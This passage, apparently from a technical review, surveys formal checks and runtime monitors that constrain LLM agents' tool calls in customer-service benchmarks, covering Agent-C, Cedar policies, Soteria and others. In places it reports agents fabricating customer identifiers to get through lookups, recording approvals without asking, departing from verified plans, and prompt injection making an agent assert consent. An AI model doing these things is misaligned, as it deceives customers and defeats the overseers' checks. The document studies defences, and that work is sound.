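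The GPT-4o figure is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current systems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4 and 100 per cent accuracy on two datasets for translation into temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The system generates several candidate formulas, finds where their meanings differ, and uses the differences to reach a common answer. Before the test, however, its developers removed 48.43 per cent of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, and an airline cannot remove the ambiguous parts of its policy in the same way. On driving law, the main limitation was that the formulas lacked basic terms for what the law covers.

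In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured errors in the rules themselves. They had a 26-billion-parameter model extract rules from the policies in τ²-bench, using a fixed list of conditions. Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 named real tools but could not work as written. In the retail domain, an instruction to authenticate the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. Simple checks against the list of tools and their arguments can find and repair such deadlocks without a solver.

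These checks do not establish that a rule has the right meaning. In a telecom domain, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request became a rule against sending one while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded without it. Replay works well for finding rules that block too much, but a rule that blocks too little produces no such refusals.

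For a checker that enforces rules, the dangerous error is allowing something the rules forbid. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a formula sufficient if it allows only what the intended rule allows. A formula that allowed cancellation only on the 24-hour ground, and never for partly flown trips, would be sufficient. It would refuse some customers who have a right to cancel, but it would never allow a forbidden cancellation.

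In their method, a model generates several candidate formulas for a rule, and a solver orders them from strict to permissive. For the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, the candidates range from requiring certificates plus a signed token to accepting any valid credential. A model in a second role judges each step from a stricter candidate to a weaker one by checking whether the additional cases still satisfy the rule. Wrongly rejecting a step makes the result stricter than necessary, and only wrongly accepting one can let a violation through.

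In 20 cases that experts judged, all drawn from security rules for Amazon's cloud, this method never chose a formula that was too weak. Choosing the most common candidate instead gave a formula that was too weak in five of the 20. For 152 further statements, a model flagged suspicious choices, and the researchers confirmed that three were too weak. They did not inspect the unflagged choices, so there may be more. The proof of safety also assumes that the model is right whenever it accepts a step.

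A proof assistant does not remove this dependence on translation. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a specification for each policy rule and then a checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the specification agrees with the English rule, so other projects, including *Soteria*, have people check the specifications by hand.

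### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The Amazon tool in Winston and colleagues' third method is part of a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. Its first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared four months before the airline study, so it was not written in response to the missing "only if". But the service uses a different test that would treat that gap differently.

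It checks a chatbot's statements, such as "you are eligible for a refund", against a formal version of the policy. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C, and a solver tests whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict on the claim. If M is the formal policy, the answer is Valid when

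M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. A conclusion that is only consistent with them gets the weaker verdict Satisfiable.

Winston and colleagues' checker runs a call if permission is consistent with the rules. The table compares this with a checker that runs a call only if permission follows from the rules. In every case in the table, the customer has an unflown ticket and no other grounds for cancelling.

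| Rules in the encoding | Hours since booking | Permission must be consistent | Permission must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" only | 10 | runs | runs |
| "If" only | 60 | runs, wrongly | blocked |
| "Only if" only | 10 | runs | blocked, wrongly |
| "Only if" only | 60 | blocked | blocked |
| Both | 10 | runs | runs |
| Both | 60 | blocked | blocked |

An incomplete encoding or a missing fact can lead to violations under the consistency test, but leads to unnecessary refusals under the stricter test. For example, if the schema for the cancel tool omitted insurance, Z3 could treat the customer as insured, and the consistency test would let the call run. The stricter test would hold the call until someone supplied the fact. Neither test detects a fact that is present but false.

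An and colleagues tested the service on questions about public policy documents, without human correction of the formal policies. They report 99.4 per cent soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. As with conformance, a checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. The service approved 179 of 1,689 cases, and 10 of these approvals, about one in 18, were wrong. It approved only 14.9 per cent of the valid answers. An ordinary panel of three language-model judges approved 32.4 per cent of them but made 30 wrong approvals.

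The low approval rate is deliberate. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval is worse than sending a case to a person. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon article for startups, states that more than 99 per cent of Valid verdicts on this benchmark were correct, but the counts in An and colleagues' paper give 94.4 per cent.

A smaller case study tested the effect of human review on rules drawn from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. With rules formalised automatically, the service approved 13 of 62 test answers, two of them wrongly. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20, all correctly, out of 44 that it should have approved. About a third of the tests were not used in the revision.

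One of the errors arose because the document first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and only later lists exceptions. The automatic translation turned both passages into unconditional rules, so they contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding. The document also offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. No translator could resolve that ambiguity, because only the airline can decide who qualifies.

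The service takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to return its findings. It doesn't block anything itself, so the application using it has to handle any statement that fails.

### Cedar policies in AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a separate product for controlling agents' actions, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts agents' calls to tools and tests each one against rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rights. A Cedar rule states who may do what to which resource, and under which conditions. Customers can write the rules themselves or describe them in English for the service to convert into Cedar.

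Cedar supplies the missing "only if" by default, because the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. A rule that permits cancellation within 24 hours needs no second rule to block cancellation after 60 hours. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. The default block does not correct a permission that is too broad.

According to Buliani and colleagues, before a customer deploys a policy, automated reasoning looks for rules that would allow every request of a given kind, rules that would deny everything, and rules that have no effect. These checks can find an accidental blanket permission, but they do not compare the code with what the customer meant.

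An example in Amazon's own documentation shows the difference. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out to let one user, John, process refunds of "$500 or less". The code that follows contains the condition

context.input.amount < 500

which refuses a refund of exactly $500. None of the mistakes on Buliani and colleagues' list describes this rule, since it permits some requests and denies others. The error is harmless because it makes the rule stricter, but the opposite slip would be just as hard for these checks to detect.

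AWS limits the guarantee to traffic that passes through the gateway, so the gateway also depends on complete mediation. Customers can set it to log verdicts without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing a policy before production.

### Where the facts come from

An extraction error requires a model that extracts something. The systems differ in how much they leave to one.

| System | Facts | Source |
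|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues | All variables in the tool's schema | A language model that reads the conversation |
| An and colleagues | Premises and conclusion of an answer | Three language models that must agree |
| Yu and colleagues | Booking data, customer's confirmation | Tool results and the customer's messages |
| Reddy and colleagues | Fare, booking time, insurance, flown segments | The booking database |
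| AWS | User's name, refund amount | Login data and the call's arguments |

In the Cedar example, the user's name comes from a token, a digital credential that the login system issues, so nothing the model writes can change it. The model writes the refund amount, but this creates no extraction error because the rule tests the same number that the refund tool will pay. An agent that understated the amount to pass the check would make a smaller refund.

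Checking the 24-hour rule, by contrast, requires getting the booking time from the booking system. In τ²-bench, the airline's cancel call contains only a reservation number, and a login token would identify only the user. A developer could add the booking time to the call as an argument, but then the model would supply it, and a false value would pass the check as easily as it passed Z3.

Reddy and colleagues tested that arrangement. Before a write call runs, short programs read the database and check the proposed change against a rule, without using a language model. With four such checks, the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. Another check read correct data but applied a badly chosen rule, and only 5 per cent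 of its blocks were right. The success rate of the newer, stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in an experiment that was not repeated. The checks still intervened in 43 of its 250 runs.

Yu and colleagues also use the conversation, but exclude everything the agent says. An attacker could plant instructions in a document that make the agent write that the customer has approved a transfer, and a model that extracts facts from the whole conversation might record this as a fact. In their airline test, the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3 per cent without the checks to 2.6 per cent with them. The first figure depends heavily on how one clause about customer confirmation is read, and a more permissive reading gives 36.8 per cent. With the checks, the agent also made far fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, and its success on the tasks improved.

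Some facts, such as whether the insurance covers a customer's reason for cancelling, have no structured source. A rule can require a form, a claim number or a staff member's decision, and the checker can then test for that record. Otherwise a model has to interpret the customer's message, and the solver will treat the model's answer as a fact. Since June 2026, policies in Amazon's gateway can also include filters that look for injected instructions and sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Unlike a rule that compares a number with a limit, these filters also have to interpret text.

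## Checking each call against the run so far, and what follows a block

Winston and colleagues' solver does not use the trace, so it cannot enforce rules about the order of calls, such as checking whether a flight has been flown before cancelling it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a runtime monitor that checks each call against the calls before it.

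### How Agent-C checks a trace

Developers write Agent-C's rules with five kinds of condition, all of which can also restrict the arguments of the calls.

| Condition | What the trace must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | An earlier call to B for every call to A | Identify the customer before opening an order |
| After | A later call to B for every call to A | Close every file after opening it |
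| Seq | A call to A and a later call to B | Use a resource, then release it |
| Exists | At least one call to A that meets a test | Create resource 456 |
| Forall | Only calls to A that meet a test | Never delete the root folder |

Agent-C translates each rule into logic. A Before rule becomes

∀t: (T_t = A ∧ φ₁) → ∃t′ < t: (T_t′ = B ∧ φ₂)

where T_t is the tool called at step t, φ₁ selects the calls to A that the rule covers, and φ₂ states what the earlier call to B must satisfy. In the retail domain of τ-bench, an online shop, A is the call that opens an order and B is the call that looks up a customer by email. Here φ₂ requires that the lookup found a customer, that the order exists and that this customer owns it. The owner may not appear anywhere in the trace, so the tools' developers supply small read-only functions that fetch such facts from the shop's database.

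Before a call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the longer trace would satisfy all the rules. If an agent tries to open an order without a lookup, Agent-C rejects the call, because the lookup must come first and a later one would not satisfy the rule. If an agent opens a file, the call runs, because a later call can close the file. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker that excludes further calls and runs the Z3 check again. If the file is still open, the run ends in an error state.

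Agent-C can thus detect an unmet obligation, such as the confirmation that Ray's rule requires after a payment, but cannot make the agent fulfil it. An After rule also cannot refer to the result of the later call, so it can require the agent to call the confirmation tool but cannot require that the confirmation reach the customer.

### Steering the model to a permitted call

With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, Agent-C can read the probability of every possible next token, and it uses this access to intervene while the model is writing a call. Once the model has written the tool's name and arguments, Z3 tests the call. If the call fails, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and samples again, penalizing the choice it just rejected. In the shop example, the model may then choose the customer lookup.

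Commercial providers do not reveal all these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole output and prompts the model again. In both versions, after a fixed number of failures, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message for the model to read.

Kamath and colleagues tried both versions on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Conformance was 100 per cent either way. Discarding only part of the output raised the safe success rate (tasks completed correctly and without a violation) in retail from 36.5 to 42.1 per cent and used up to 54 per cent fewer output tokens. The guarantee therefore comes from the solver's check, and the steering affects how often the agent completes tasks safely and how many tokens it uses.

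### What the theorems and the tests establish

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that would make it impossible for the trace to satisfy the rules, and that every run satisfies the rules if it ends normally. A run that ends in the error state may leave an After rule unfulfilled.

These theorems assume that mediation is complete, that the rules are correct, and that no other process changes the tools' data during the run. An airline's database has many users, so a booking could change between the check and the call. A slow solver does not weaken the guarantee, because a call runs only if Z3 finds a valid continuation.

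The customer's explicit "yes" is harder to verify. Kamath and colleagues add a tool with which the agent records that the customer has approved an action, and a Before rule can require a call to this tool. The proof then shows only that the agent recorded an approval, which the model could do without asking the customer. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the agent's own statements from their checks.

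The main tests used the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues use "utility" to mean the safe success rate. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 per cent in every row of the table.

| Domain and model | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
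| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

If the researchers measured conformance with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, a conformance rate of 100 per cent confirms that the software works as the theorems predict, but not that the formulas capture the policy. The safe success rates are better evidence, because the benchmark checks independently whether the agent completed the task.

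The researchers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as a refund to the wrong account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in five of the 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain. The researchers listed the harmful calls for each task by hand, so this result does not depend only on the formulas. Protection against other attacks still depends on whether someone has written a rule that covers them.

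The price in time is moderate. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without any monitor.

### Trigger rules, forecasts and scores

Each rule in AgentSpec, an earlier monitor, has a trigger, a test and a response. For example, a proposed cancel call could trigger a test of the ticket type, and the response could be to block the call. AgentSpec always responds when the trigger and test apply, but it does not stop violations that its tests do not describe. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated physical environments. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, it reached only 65 to 86 per cent conformance on ordinary customer-service tasks. They say that its rules cannot refer to the tools' data, such as who owns an order. However,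 they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, for a comparison with their own system, Agent-C. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec's safe success rate was slightly higher than Agent-C's.

ProbGuard estimates how likely a violation is to occur later in the run. It learns from past runs how often an agent moves from one kind of situation to another, and represents this as a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose that in past runs, agents that had found an order but not identified the customer next identified the customer in 70 per cent of cases, looked up another order in 10 per cent, and paid a forbidden refund in 20 per cent. If identifying the customer removes the risk, the probability p of an eventual violation satisfies

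p = 0.2 + 0.1p, so p ≈ 0.22

A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would warn at this point, before the agent has proposed anything forbidden. According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in driving simulations, without false alarms. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, while agents completed 80.4 per cent of the tasks. A statistical bound relates the accuracy of its warnings to the number of past runs. Because the bound applies to a probability, it does not rule out any particular violation. It also holds only if new runs resemble the past ones, and a change of model could make them differ.

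Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal rules to score traces as well as to block calls. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If three rules have weights 5, 3 and 2, a run that breaks only the third scores 0.8. The check of each rule against the recorded trace is exact, but the developers choose the weights by judgement. A medical agent could score 0.8 after skipping the one check that mattered for the patient. During a run, AgentLTL enforces a rule only when a violation is already definite, and leaves obligations such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" for the final score.

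### What agents do after a block

Many designs assume that an agent can recover from a refusal. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, states this assumption for a checker that tests each shell command without considering earlier calls, for example by looking for options that the program does not have. If the checker wrongly refuses a command, the agent has to try again, whereas a wrong command that runs without an error message may corrupt a file unnoticed. Accepting some wrong refusals to prevent such damage is reasonable if the agent then finds a better command.

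Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to rule violations by testing seven models on synthetic arithmetic tasks. When the monitor blocked a call with a warning but let the same call through if the agent repeated it, the average score rose for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. When the monitor instead ended the run after three violations of the same rule, three of the seven models scored lower than with no enforcement. They add that stopping midway can do harm, since an agent may have completed half of a transaction.

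In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from blocked calls on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the baseline, every call runs immediately. In the two supervised versions, the same model acts in turn as planner, actor and verifier, and only one version gives the verifier the explicit policy rules. Because the verifier is a language model, its decisions carry no formal guarantee. After a rejection, the actor reads the reason and can revise its call. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal runs anyway.

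Over 2,970 runs, an audit program looked for actions before the customer was identified, actions without the customer's consent, and made-up data. The safe success rate is

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if run i reached the correct final state and Vᵢ is 1 if it contained a violation.

| Domain and model | Success, baseline | Safe success, baseline | Success, verifier with policy | Safe success, verifier with policy |
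|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-OSS-20B | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Retail, GPT-OSS-20B | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| Airline, GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| Retail, GLM-4-9B | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant proposals, but the rate of safe success stayed below 5 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and version. Supervision also required 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though part of the increase came from the planner rather than the verifier.

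In this study, a verifier with a high reported interception rate did little to make these agents succeed safely. The safe-success rate was already close to zero without a verifier and rose slightly with one in three of the table's four rows, so the table does not show that blocking made safe success worse.

### Invented identifiers and recovery rates

Made-up data explains much of the gap between interception and safe success. The audit found it in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs (elsewhere the paper gives this figure as a share of the unsafe runs). Typically, the model fills a required field with a plausible value instead of asking the customer again. If the lookup tool accepts the value, later steps look as though the agent had identified the customer. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent entered a placeholder name and postcode. The lookup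 worked, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

Dantas and colleagues describe such made-up data as a way round the monitor after it blocks the legitimate route. But that run came from the baseline, which had no verifier. The verifier's instructions also required it to approve every customer lookup, because agents need lookups to establish identity. This may explain why made-up data remained so common even though the verifier stopped 94 per cent of the violations it recognised.

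Sah and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. The check needs no language model. It would also have to accept details from the customer's messages, because the first lookup has no earlier results to check against. Agent-C's lookup rule partly addresses the problem, since an invented identity does not open another customer's order. But the rule accepts any email address that belongs to the order's owner, even one the model guessed.

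An agent can recover as intended after a block. In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier, but the database showed an older booking. The agent was about to cancel and refund the ticket when the verifier rejected the plan. The agent then explained the policy and offered to transfer the customer to a member of staff, which was the correct outcome.

Sah and colleagues report that, for GPT-OSS-20B, about 21 per cent of airline runs with a block ended in success, and almost none did in retail. The retail figure comes from three safety rejections, none of which led to success, so the true rate could be as high as 63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In the airline domain, 8 of 25 safety rejections led to success, which is compatible with a true rate of about 15 to 54 per cent.

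The agents usually failed even without a block, and runs with rejections alone succeeded only slightly less often. Over both models, 21.3 per cent of supervised runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7 per cent of those with rejections only. The rate was 7.7 per cent for runs with both rejections and tool errors, though harder tasks may cause more of both. The rule that allows the last proposal to execute after three rejections had little effect, because only 28 of the 1,980 supervised runs had that many.

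Larger models may recover better, but size cannot be the only reason. Qwen3-8B, smaller than both models in the study, reached 42.1 per cent safe success in retail with Agent-C. That figure is not directly comparable with the study's, because Sah and colleagues' audit also penalised made-up identifiers and the two teams used different models to play the customer.

### Why permitted calls can add up to a failed task

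If a monitor prevents every violation, Vᵢ is 0 in every run, and the safe success rate equals the ordinary success rate of the monitored agent. Perfect enforcement can therefore bring conformance to 100 per cent, but the safe success rate still depends on how often the agent completes tasks within the rules.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5's airline results, for example, Agent-C raised conformance by 30 percentage points, or 15 of the 50 tasks, but safe success by only 1.5 points, less than one task on average. Most of the additional runs that obeyed the policy therefore still failed the task. In retail, conformance rose by 7 points and safe success by about 4. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can easily fix a skipped customer lookup by making it, whereas a blocked booking change may require a different solution.

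A task can also fail without any block. Suppose a customer who booked this morning wants to cancel and take a later flight. The agent cancels the booking and then finds that the later flight is full. The policy permitted both calls, but the customer now has no trip. A Before rule requiring the agent to check for seats first would prevent this mistake, but it would not find the customer another flight.

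Training can improve the agent's own accuracy and compliance. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model using their compliance score as part of the reward. Its share of correct answers on their benchmark rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent, and its compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78. The tasks were synthetic and the model still broke rules, so such training complements a monitor but cannot replace its guarantee.

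### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues assessed nine principal claims from their 38 studies with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of these weaknesses it has: study limitations, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and imprecision, such as when only one study exists. Seven claims ended at Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the 100 per cent conformance of runtime enforcement.

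The review rated no claims High and two Moderate. One of the two is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write temporal formulas with correct syntax more than 90 per cent of the time. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, which would lower every rating in the review by one level, except those already at the lowest.

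These grades apply to measured results, such as how often Agent-C helps an agent finish a task. Nobody has repeated Agent-C's experiments, but that does not make the proofs about it less valid.

The review reports no known exact replication of the verifier-tax figures, but it cites two preprints with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying all safety constraints. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests that its size depends on the agent's design. The review's claim that "Enforcement reduces SSR" goes beyond Sah and colleagues' data. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, safe success rose with enforcement, and He and colleagues report a contrary result for plans verified in advance.

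One person selected the review's studies, without publicly registering a plan beforehand or recording individual exclusions. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and judged the results separately. They agreed well on what to include, but the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies and turned up ten eligible studies that the first had missed. All three would have excluded three of the four studies that the review cites for its claim about syntax, because no agent in those three studies produces a plan.

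The review also states that no study reports how enforcement affects total task time, but Kamath and colleagues do. It lists no results that conflict with the claim of 100 per cent conformance, although AgentSpec, one of the two systems the claim is based on, scored much lower in Kamath and colleagues' tests. Including that result would not change the claim's grade, which is already the lowest.

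## Proving a plan correct before the agent acts

When a monitor blocks a call, it can return the reason, but the agent still has to find another way to finish the task. The agents that Sah and colleagues tested rarely did. Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, works out a permitted way to do the task in advance. A language model writes a plan for the whole task, and a program verifier checks the plan against the rules before the first tool call. The agent then works from the plan while a runtime monitor checks each call.

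### What the verifier checks

The planner, a language model, writes the plan in a small programming language. A plan is a set of states, and in each one it makes at most one tool call, can store the result in a variable, and moves to another state. When a state has several possible moves, each has a guard, which is a condition on the stored values that must be true for the plan to take that move. The plan ends in an accepting state if the task is complete, or in a halting state if it cannot safely continue.

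Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks three properties of the plan:

- Tool contracts: every call meets the tool's precondition. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method.
- Progress: execution can reach every state, and at least one guard is always true there, so the plan cannot get stuck.
- Policy compliance: every path to an end state satisfies every policy formula.

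Dafny does not know what the tools will return, so it relies on their contracts. For each state s, Soteria builds a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's variables could have there. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, which is what the contract promises about the result, and a guard adds its own condition. The proof obligation for a call to tool a with arguments v is then

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P_a(v)

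where g is the guard on the move and P_a is the tool's precondition. If any check fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests.

### A plan that omits the flown check

To show how the verifier finds an error, He and colleagues use this plan for cancelling reservation RES123:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | resv = Get-Resv(rid) | CHECK_AGE |
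| CHECK_AGE | hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time) | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel-Resv(rid, reason) | DONE |

The plan applies the simplified 24-hour rule but never checks whether the passenger has flown part of the trip. It passes the progress check because hrs is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

To check policy compliance, Soteria adds variables that exist only for the proof. They include a step counter and a log of calls for each tool that the formulas mention. If C is the log of cancellations and N the log of flown checks, the rule about flown trips becomes the following condition at every end state:

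∀i < |C|. ∃j < |N|. N[j].step < C[i].step ∧ N[j].rid = C[i].rid ∧ N[j].result = true

On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, C is empty, so the condition holds trivially. On the path to DONE, C has one entry and N has none, so no j can satisfy the condition. Dafny reports the failed assertion, and Soteria rejects the plan and returns the violated formula to the planner.

The plan needs both a No-Flown call before the cancellation and a guard that stops it from cancelling a partly flown trip. The call alone is not enough because the condition requires its result to be true, and Dafny has to allow for the case where it is false. A test with an unflown trip would not reveal that the guard was missing, but the proof covers both results.

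### Sub-plans and judgements by a model

Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The verifier checks each sub-plan separately. A larger plan can then call the sub-plan like a tool, and the larger plan's proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. The share of planning turns that produced a fully verified plan rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

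Some steps need a judgement that no formula captures. A plan can delegate these to a language model and state a condition that the answer must meet. In one example, the model chooses flights and must return at least one, each with enough seats. Dafny assumes the answer meets this condition, and Soteria checks it when the answer arrives. The proof does not cover whether the flights suit the customer.

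Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, so plans cannot include loops in which the agent goes back and tries again until something works.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* and on 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark with long sequences of operations on files and documents. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and with agents guarded by AgentSpec, by a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts, or by a language model that judges each call.

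Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark. The highest conformance of any other system was 93 per cent. The table shows results for the strongest model and for GPT-5.4-mini. The two baseline columns each give the best result among the four alternatives, which does not always come from the same system.

| Benchmark and model | Best baseline, task completed | Best baseline, completed without violation | Soteria, both measures |
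|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Retail, GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

Opus gained so much in retail because, without Soteria, it often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a member of staff. It made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, it made the change in all of them, because the plan specified which call to make next. An unverified plan could specify the same call, so the gain is not clearly due to the proof.

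With Opus, Soteria completed 8 of 43 Toolathlon tasks (18.6 per cent). The unguarded agent completed 13, but only 5 without a violation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Soteria completed 4 tasks and AgentSpec completed 9, only one of them without a violation. Soteria had perfect conformance with both models but completed fewer tasks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the violations would do. Many Toolathlon formulas require precautions, such as listing a directory before writing to it, and skipping one often does no damage.

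Soteria also costs more than the unguarded agent in conversations, because the planner writes a new plan whenever the customer replies. It raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 with Opus and from $0.020 to $0.134 with Gemini 3 Flash. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper there with all four models.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three revisions per plan to save money. Soteria's mean success rate was 50.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 46.3 to 55.3), and AgentSpec's was 48.0 per cent (45.5 to 50.5). With this model and revision limit, the data do not show a clear advantage in success for Soteria, but it had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run of 50 tasks.

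### How much the proof contributes

In an ablation study on the airline tasks, He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, with two models, to see how each part affected the safe success rate.

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
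| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification removed three violations for each model. It raised success by one task out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and did not raise it for Gemini. These differences may be due to chance, since the number of violations by the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent had a standard deviation of 4.2 over five runs. Having a plan at all made a larger difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which committed 29 violations without one. Gemini committed 25 without a plan, so an unverified plan did not help it.

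The monitor removed all the remaining violations. With it, Gemini succeeded on 12 more tasks, while the share of tasks completed by any means stayed at 62 per cent. Blocking did not reduce the number of completed tasks here, although many discussions of a "verifier tax" describe such a reduction. This is plausibly because many violations were skipped checks, which an agent can easily carry out after being blocked.

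The study does not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so its results do not show whether the proof helps an agent recover from a block or whether any reasonable plan would do. Verification could still be useful for finding a dead end before the agent has changed anything, but the published results do not measure this benefit separately.

### The gap between the plan and the agent

According to He and colleagues, violations can occur after verification for two reasons. The planner may run out of revisions before Dafny has proved every formula, in which case Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan. The executor, the language model that makes the calls, may also depart from the plan.

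The second reason probably matters more once sub-plans are available. In the test of sub-plans, Dafny fully verified 65 of 68 plans, yet 12 violations remained in the configuration without a monitor. This evidence is not conclusive, because the three unverified plans could account for several violations each.

In Soteria's standard mode, the executor's prompt contains the plan as a flowchart, which Soteria shortens as results arrive. If Hours-Diff returns 26, for instance, Soteria removes the branch that leads to cancellation. But the executor can still propose any tool call. The theorem covers every possible tool result on every path through the plan, but it applies to a run only if the executor stays on one of those paths. That depends on the outputs of a neural network, which Dafny proves nothing about. If the executor proposes Cancel-Resv when the flowchart shows No-Flown, the proof is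 still valid, but only the monitor prevents the violation.

He and colleagues also describe a strict mode in which software permits only the moves that the verified plan allows. Every run then follows a path that Dafny has checked, so no separate monitor is needed. Tool calls cannot depart from the plan, but the agent is less flexible. If a customer asks to cancel RES123 and also asks about RES456, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup of RES456 when the plan expects a cancellation. The paper reports no test results for this mode.

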